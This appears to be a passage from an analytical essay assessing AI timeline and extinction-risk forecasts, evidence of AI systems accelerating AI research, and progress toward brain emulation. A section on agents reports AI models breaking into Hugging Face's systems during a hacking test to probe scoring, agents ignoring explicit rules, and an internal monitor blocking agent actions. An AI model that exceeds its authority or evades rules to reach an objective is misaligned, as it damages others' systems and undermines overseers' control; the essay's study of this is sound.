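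Enough time has passed to check some of the 2016 survey's shorter-range forecasts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do so about three years early. The same group expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none did. Nordmann's minute-taker had hoped for brain–computer interfaces as fast as speech by 2020, and these did not arrive in time either.

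### AI 2027 and the forecasts of 2026

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes, nearly month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Unlike most such stories, it contains many checkable figures. Early in 2026, members of the team graded its predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario and that most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

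If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. This assumes the lag stays constant even once AI systems are supposed to speed up research, which nobody has yet observed. The grade also covers only 2025, when the scenario mostly extends existing trends, and a forecaster can be nearly right about that year and still be wrong about the intelligence explosion that follows. The authors graded their own forecast, as Kurzweil did, although they concluded that they had been too optimistic about speed.

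Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the April and May 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

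On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, dates have moved much further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median date for the first general AI system was 2062, 42 years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The date for a "weakly general" system was then August 2028.

People disagree about how much to trust these forecasts. Critics called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no questions about AI "near chance". Metaculus rejected this in an analysis of its own forecasts, partly because its Brier score of 0.207 is better than a coin flip's 0.25. It is not much better, though. A well-calibrated forecaster who was always about 71% sure of the answer would also score about 0.207. Metaculus reports that its forecasters did better on questions about dates and quantities.

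The differences between these forecasts partly reflect different definitions. Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written about AI between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. If experts can't agree on whether AGI already exists, nobody can grade a forecast of when it will arrive unless the forecaster specified a test in advance.

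### Why short-range skill may not carry over

The institute used its tournament data to test whether people's accuracy on short-range questions could help identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. It found no significant correlation between accuracy and those estimates.

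There are several reasons to expect this. Forecasters learn from feedback, which takes weeks for a question about troops in Mali and decades for a question about 2100. Tournament organisers also choose questions with clear answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that such questions do not resemble messy real-world situations. Finally, "more of the same" is a good guess about most short periods, so a person can score well by being slow to expect change, but that habit would make her forecasts less accurate in a period of radical change.

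Even a steady trend may be a poor guide to the capabilities that result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Some developers have tried to avoid the delay by testing AI forecasters on questions that already have answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several such studies, casts doubt on their claims that AI matches superforecasters, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

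Before their own tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate how the long term will go.

Forecasts of very small probabilities are also hard to check when they concern a single event. If one forecaster rates each of 400 independent dangers at 1% and another rates each at 3%, the first expects four to happen and the second expects twelve, so we could probably tell who was right. Human extinction is a single danger, and if it happens nobody will be left to check the forecasts. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at about 3%. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour the superforecasters'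 figure by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962/0.97), which is almost no evidence about who was better calibrated.

The superforecasters' mistakes about language models don't settle how likely AGI is to cause extinction either. A forecaster might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the chance of extinction from it at 0.4%. If she became certain that AGI was coming and changed nothing else, her extinction figure would rise only to 0.5%. She might have to raise it further if AGI came early enough to leave people less time to prepare. But most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do, which nobody has tested.

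### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the strongest case against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They contrast extinction by AI with car accidents, which insurers can count, and asteroid strikes, whose risk astronomers can calculate from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no such theory, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgment alone. They regard these estimates as guesses that look more precise than they are. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not such a reason.

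The published figures support them on precision:

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2024 respondents | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Existential catastrophe, if human-level machines exist | Long run | Mean 18% |
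| Their most-cited AI authors | The same | Long run | Mean 8% |

Individual answers vary even more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several from current and former staff of AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and some said too little is known to estimate it.

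These forecasters were often answering different questions, and the differences get lost when others repeat the numbers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question also covered people permanently losing power while staying alive. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts rated 18 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far from extinction.

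Agreement also doesn't always mean that a number is reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

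Grace replies that nobody should rely on the exact figure, and that "this general belief in a non-minuscule risk is much more telling". In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, which would be hard to explain if the field regarded the danger as science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that combining a thousand guesses made without evidence does not produce evidence. But AI researchers have some relevant knowledge, such as how well they can control the systems they build now. Their worry therefore counts for more than a guess by strangers, even if it does not justify a percentage.

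Defenders of the numbers can also reply to Nordmann that setting a danger aside already involves judging how likely it is. If a minister doesn't state her estimate, nobody can tell whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million. Once she gives a number, critics can at least ask what would change it. The tournament's participants argued with one another for months and could win money for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups were supposed to converge but in most categories did not. The tournament still showed where they disagreed and by how much.

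Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments respond to the danger with policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including one close to zero. Grunwald gives the same advice for forecasts that differ moderately, but the gap in the tournament was wider than in his energy scenarios, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters'.

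## What AI systems of 2026 show about self-improvement

People can already check whether AI systems speed up AI research, which is one step in the argument behind forecasts of extinction. Nobody can check the forecasts themselves in time to use the result. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis wrote in November 2025 that, sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed any of the phenomena that the argument for catastrophe requires. He listed sustained recursive self-improvement (AI systems that keep building better AI systems), autonomous strategic awareness, and "intractable lethal misalignment" (AI systems with deadly aims that nobody can correct). Most of the evidence published since then concerns self-improvement.

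### El Louadi's evidence

El Louadi reports that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. He adds that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI from 2023 to 2025.

His numbers are less convincing. He sees a sign of diminishing returns in yearly research spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while gains on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as systems approach full marks, however quickly the systems are improving.

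He also presents a graph in which "observed" progress follows a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power for training, using a published formula that relates computing power to error. The line would look the same if AI systems had discovered better training methods in 2025, so it cannot be evidence that they didn't.

The sixty years without an intelligence explosion also aren't much evidence against Good's mechanism, because it starts only when machines can design machines. Until then, supporters and sceptics both expect no explosion. Better evidence will come from the period in which AI systems do a large share of AI research, which has only just begun.

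### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works now.

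METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

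A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The 50% chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon it puts at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

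In early 2025, the best systems had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to about a fifth, so the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days.

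The newest values also suggest that the trend has sped up. METR added OpenAI's o3, the model with the 110-minute horizon, to its chart in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been under seven hours by then. Reaching 16 hours takes a doubling about every four months. (The larger set of tasks may explain part of the difference.)

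METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because the formula's result depends heavily on b. For a system that succeeds at 70% of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 19 hours if b is 1 and about 44 hours if b is ½. Only results on longer tasks can show which value is right, and Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

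The shape of the trend matters a great deal to the argument about an intelligence explosion, because most accounts of an explosion assume hyperbolic growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fit the data much better than hyperbolic growth. The doubling time has since shortened, but METR can no longer measure long horizons well enough to tell whether it is still shortening.

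The tasks are also tidier than most work, with full instructions and results that a computer can score. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because experienced employees have a lot of unwritten knowledge about their projects. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Horizons also don't show why systems are improving. Longer horizons could come entirely from the work of human researchers with bigger computers.

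### How much AI research AI systems do

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

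Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have to trust both the company and the models it is rating. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If we treat the percentages as shares of working time, Thorstad's formula for bottlenecks shows that AI can speed up research more by helping with most of the work than by leading a quarter of it. If Claude instantly did the 26% it leads and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times faster.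 But if the 90% in which AI at least collaborates went 2.25 times faster, research would go twice as fast.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days for, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This is also a company's measurement of its own system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

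### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the research questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that new data no longer resemble the old.

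Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1.

The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which people did. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

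The agents lacked judgment. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring the persona question but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. Both also asked AI reviewers for criticism and received many of the objections the human authors later made, but they responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

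Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred those. More importantly, nobody gave the same questions to human researchers with a six-day deadline, and most of them would probably have failed too. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unused, which is stronger evidence of poor judgment. More time alone probably would not have made the papers succeed.

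Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of the development may consist of improving measurable things, such as the speed of a training program, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks. If so, companies could use agents to speed up AI progress a great deal, even if the agents kept writing bad papers.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

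In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

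METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading even if literally correct. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

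METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an alarmed commentary by thezvi, quotes METR's central result that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken Anthropic about two years.

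The estimate depends on the data and the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic earlier reported 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company has not released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range of estimates from other ways of analysing the benchmarks.

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
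|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's figure, with them | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration added 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so by this rough estimate AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

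Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had made similar objections to a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

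Both numbers could still be right. If AI makes people 12 times faster at work that takes up 55% of their time, and no faster at the rest, the company as a whole works about twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic once Claude was producing more of the code.

There are good reasons for caution about METR's result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development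 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to withhold it, but readers still can't check the conclusion. METR does not accept payment for its work, which makes its assessment more credible than Anthropic's own, but its researchers say they are very unsure how to interpret some of what they saw.

Despite these doubts, El Louadi's account of AI progress as something people achieve with ever larger computers is out of date, because AI now probably contributes to its own improvement at one leading company. He is still right that no one has seen *sustained* and *autonomous* self-improvement. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

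### Agents that exceeded their authority

El Louadi's other two phenomena concern the goals of AI systems. He pointed out that language models tend to flatter their users, and took this as evidence that they are too deferential to fit the story of a hostile superintelligence.

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times without permission. In the best-known case, mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI found that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The models were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

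These incidents are strong evidence that an agent may pursue an assigned objective by means nobody allowed, but much weaker evidence that any agent has a lasting goal of its own. An agent might break into a computer to get a high score or to gain power. To tell these motives apart, researchers could give agents the same opportunity when breaking in would not improve their score. If the agents stopped breaking in, the score would be the more likely motive.

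AI agents sometimes disobey instructions without a purpose. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how many pages to write, and gained nothing by it. The researchers found no significant cheating in the logs, and the agents dropped their more attractive claims when experiments failed to support them.

The break-ins are still harmful, because damage to a company's systems is just as bad when the agent was only trying to get a good score. If more capable agents behaved the same way, they could do far more harm without any hostility towards people.

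Anthropic has published figures on how often its agents attempt things they shouldn't. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checks every action on the company's main internal platform, where about 30,000 agents are at work at any time. In August the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, how many were false alarms, or how many dangerous actions the monitor missed.

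### Use outside the laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly even if the technology improves quickly. Revenue growth might seem to contradict them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026.

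Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of two companies that are growing at different rates. According to Todd, OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

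Tenfold growth is still extraordinary. But a few software companies running thousands of agents could account for much of the revenue, so it does not show how many hospitals, courts or factories have changed the way they work. METR's comparison with a new hire suggests one reason they might be slow to change, since an agent that can finish a tidy 16-hour task may still lack the background knowledge an ordinary job requires.

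### Observed, partly observed and not observed

| Claim | State in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems complete ever longer well-specified tasks | Observed | New, longer tasks on which the horizon stops growing |
| AI does a large share of AI research under supervision | Observed, by the companies' own count | Outside raters who find a much smaller share |
| Agents exceed their authority to reach an assigned objective | Observed | Already established; the rate could fall |
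| AI speeds up AI progress | Partly observed, at one company | The same measurement at other companies, with messier tasks and less redaction |
| AI does open-ended research | Partly observed: engineering but not judgment | Repeats of Kirgis and colleagues' test with newer models, more questions and a human comparison group |
| AI builds its successor without people | Not observed | Work at AL5 that outsiders have checked |
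| Each round of improvement comes faster than the last | Not observed over several rounds | Doublings of capability that keep getting shorter as AI does more of the research |
| Agents have lasting goals of their own | Not observed | The same forbidden behaviour in unrelated tasks where it earns nothing |
| Developers cannot correct dangerous aims | Not observed | Such aims returning after repeated attempts to remove them |

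Believers and sceptics can accept nearly everything in this table and still make very different predictions. thezvi says that naively extrapolating METR's results puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. On this view, people who underestimated recent progress should expect to do so again.

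A sceptic can cite the same report but emphasise the figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, or the 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range. She can add that assisting people is easier than replacing them, and that Opus 4.8 showed little sign of being able to judge which research was worth doing. Believers will answer that Anthropic has since trained better models, which Kirgis and colleagues did not test.

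They also disagree about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident, and its view changed several times during the investigation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because its curves have not flattened. That is weak evidence because a curve that will flatten later looks much like exponential growth at first, as METR observes about time horizons.

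Present data can do little to settle how fast AI self-improvement will accelerate. Suppose that AI assistance raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1.7 while the models made what used to be two years' worth of progress. A sceptic might expect each further two years' worth to add another 0.7, which would put the pace at about 2.4 a year from now and keep it rising without ever becoming infinite. A believer might expect each further two years' worth to multiply the pace by 1.7 again, which would put it at about 3.1 a year from now. Under that rule the pace would become infinite a little over a year later, so the rule would have to fail before then. METR's range for the present pace, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the gap between 2.4 and 3.1, so an equally rough measurement in late 2027 could not distinguish the two forecasts.

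## How far brain emulation has come

Uploading has a clearer target than superintelligence, because the brain to be copied already exists. Nobody can specify a finished superintelligence, so it is hard to say how far away one is. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew this contrast in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Experts on brain scanning, computing and neurobiology attended, as did Rebecca Roache, who defended speculative ethics against Nordmann the following year.

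### The roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that a technology nobody has built invites hand-waving and untestable claims. They adopted Nick Szabo's remedy, "falsifiable design", in which anyone who proposes such a technology lists the assumptions that nobody has tested in a laboratory and describes experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. They were trying to investigate the "if", which Nordmann had complained that enthusiasts never do.

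*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that produce it. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

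Making an emulation takes six steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its fine structure.
2. Scan it, usually by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one with an electron microscope.
3. Trace every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Infer how each neuron and synapse behaves.
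5. Simulate the whole network, along with a body and surroundings.
6. Validate the result against the activity and behaviour of the original.

According to the roadmap, we could emulate a brain by knowing its parts and the rules by which they affect one another, without understanding how it produces thought. This assumes scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer processes can be summarised without changing the outcome. Computers have this property, since we can predict what a program does from its bits without following the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

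Nobody knew in 2008 which level of detail would be enough, so the roadmap estimated the computing power for each.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year at a cost of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| The electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| The chemicals in each part as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

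(The earlier dates extend the trend in supercomputers, and the later ones the trend in ordinary computers.)

Most workshop participants expected the answer to be in the first three rows. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrical models are enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century. On the slower trend, meeting that date requires spending about $1 billion on hardware instead of $1 million, which moves the date from 2068 to about 2049. Like Moravec's, these dates concern only the hardware.

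The roadmap was more accurate about hardware than about the likely obstacles. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simple neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power or of money for scanning facilities was most likely to hold back large simulations. They also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, computers are fast enough to emulate a worm, but nobody has done it convincingly.

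### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. They assembled the diagram from pieces of several worms.

The best models reproduce only a little of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can demonstrate basic crawling. In its current version, signals go from the simulated nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot react to anything. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes feedback and wriggles towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It has 136 neurons, 45% of the total, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90%. Real worms also learn which smells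 mean food, search for food when it runs out, and sleep.

Researchers still lack the data on what the worm's neurons do that they would need to emulate its brain. They have never recorded more than about half of the neurons at once. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity at most about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how much extra data improved the predictions, and estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

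### The fly that nobody uploaded

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which every neuron follows the same simple rules. The model ignores differences in cell shape and most of the chemistry, but it predicted which neurons respond to particular sensations and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. This is good evidence for the roadmap's approach because it shows that wiring alone carries a lot of information.

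In March 2026 the chief executive of a startup called Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for banana. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had over 125,000 neurons, about nine-tenths of the fly's brain, so the problem with the claim was not a shortage of neurons.

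Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains what was. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few hand-picked neurons and converts their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body's own software, which already knows how to walk and groom, does the rest. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them. (Another team has since mapped the fly's brain and nerve cord together, as Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports.)

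Preserving Hope points out that a short script that made the fly groom if dusty, feed if it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon admitted in its technical post that the visual activity on screen was "somewhat decorative". In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, said that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

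Some of the strongest objections came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded*. Eon's chief executive replied to critics that uploading has levels. The roadmap also defines levels, and Eon's fly does not reach the first one that counts as an emulation, which comes after a scan and a database of parts. At that level, the model must produce a substantial range of the activity typical of a real brain, such as waking or sleeping states, and Eon has not shown that its model does this.

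Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made the same criticism with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a network based on the worm's wiring to the fly's body through an artificial network that learned by trial and error, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so a walking fly is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

The researchers who ran the experiment say that a randomly wired network would have worked equally well, but a reviewer noted that they had not tried one. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might contribute something real, since worms and walking flies both need rhythmic signals. Running the same training with shuffled wiring would settle this. If the real wiring did no better than the shuffled version, the training would explain the result. The same test would be fair for other models that learn to move,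 such as the one that Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, which gives a trained controller the structure of the whole fly connectome.

### From a fly to a human

In 2025, the MICrONS project published the largest dense reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue so far, covering a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue has about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, but about ten times as many synapses (523 million). Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

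| Animal | Neurons | Connections | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About 5,000 | All |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 | Over 50 million | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | – | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 10¹¹ | About 10¹⁵ | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain |

By the roadmap's round figures, the gap between a fly and a human is

- 10¹¹ / 139,255, or about 720,000 times as many neurons
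- 10¹⁵ / 50 million, or about 20 million times as many connections

A whole mouse brain has 500 times the volume of a cubic millimetre of tissue, and a whole human brain has about 1.4 million times that volume. People had fully checked 104 of the about 16,000 cells in the human cubic millimetre.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. Imaging the brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has nearly 2,900 times the volume, so imaging one in ten years at the same speed and price would require almost 29,000 microscopes and cost roughly $570–860 billion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

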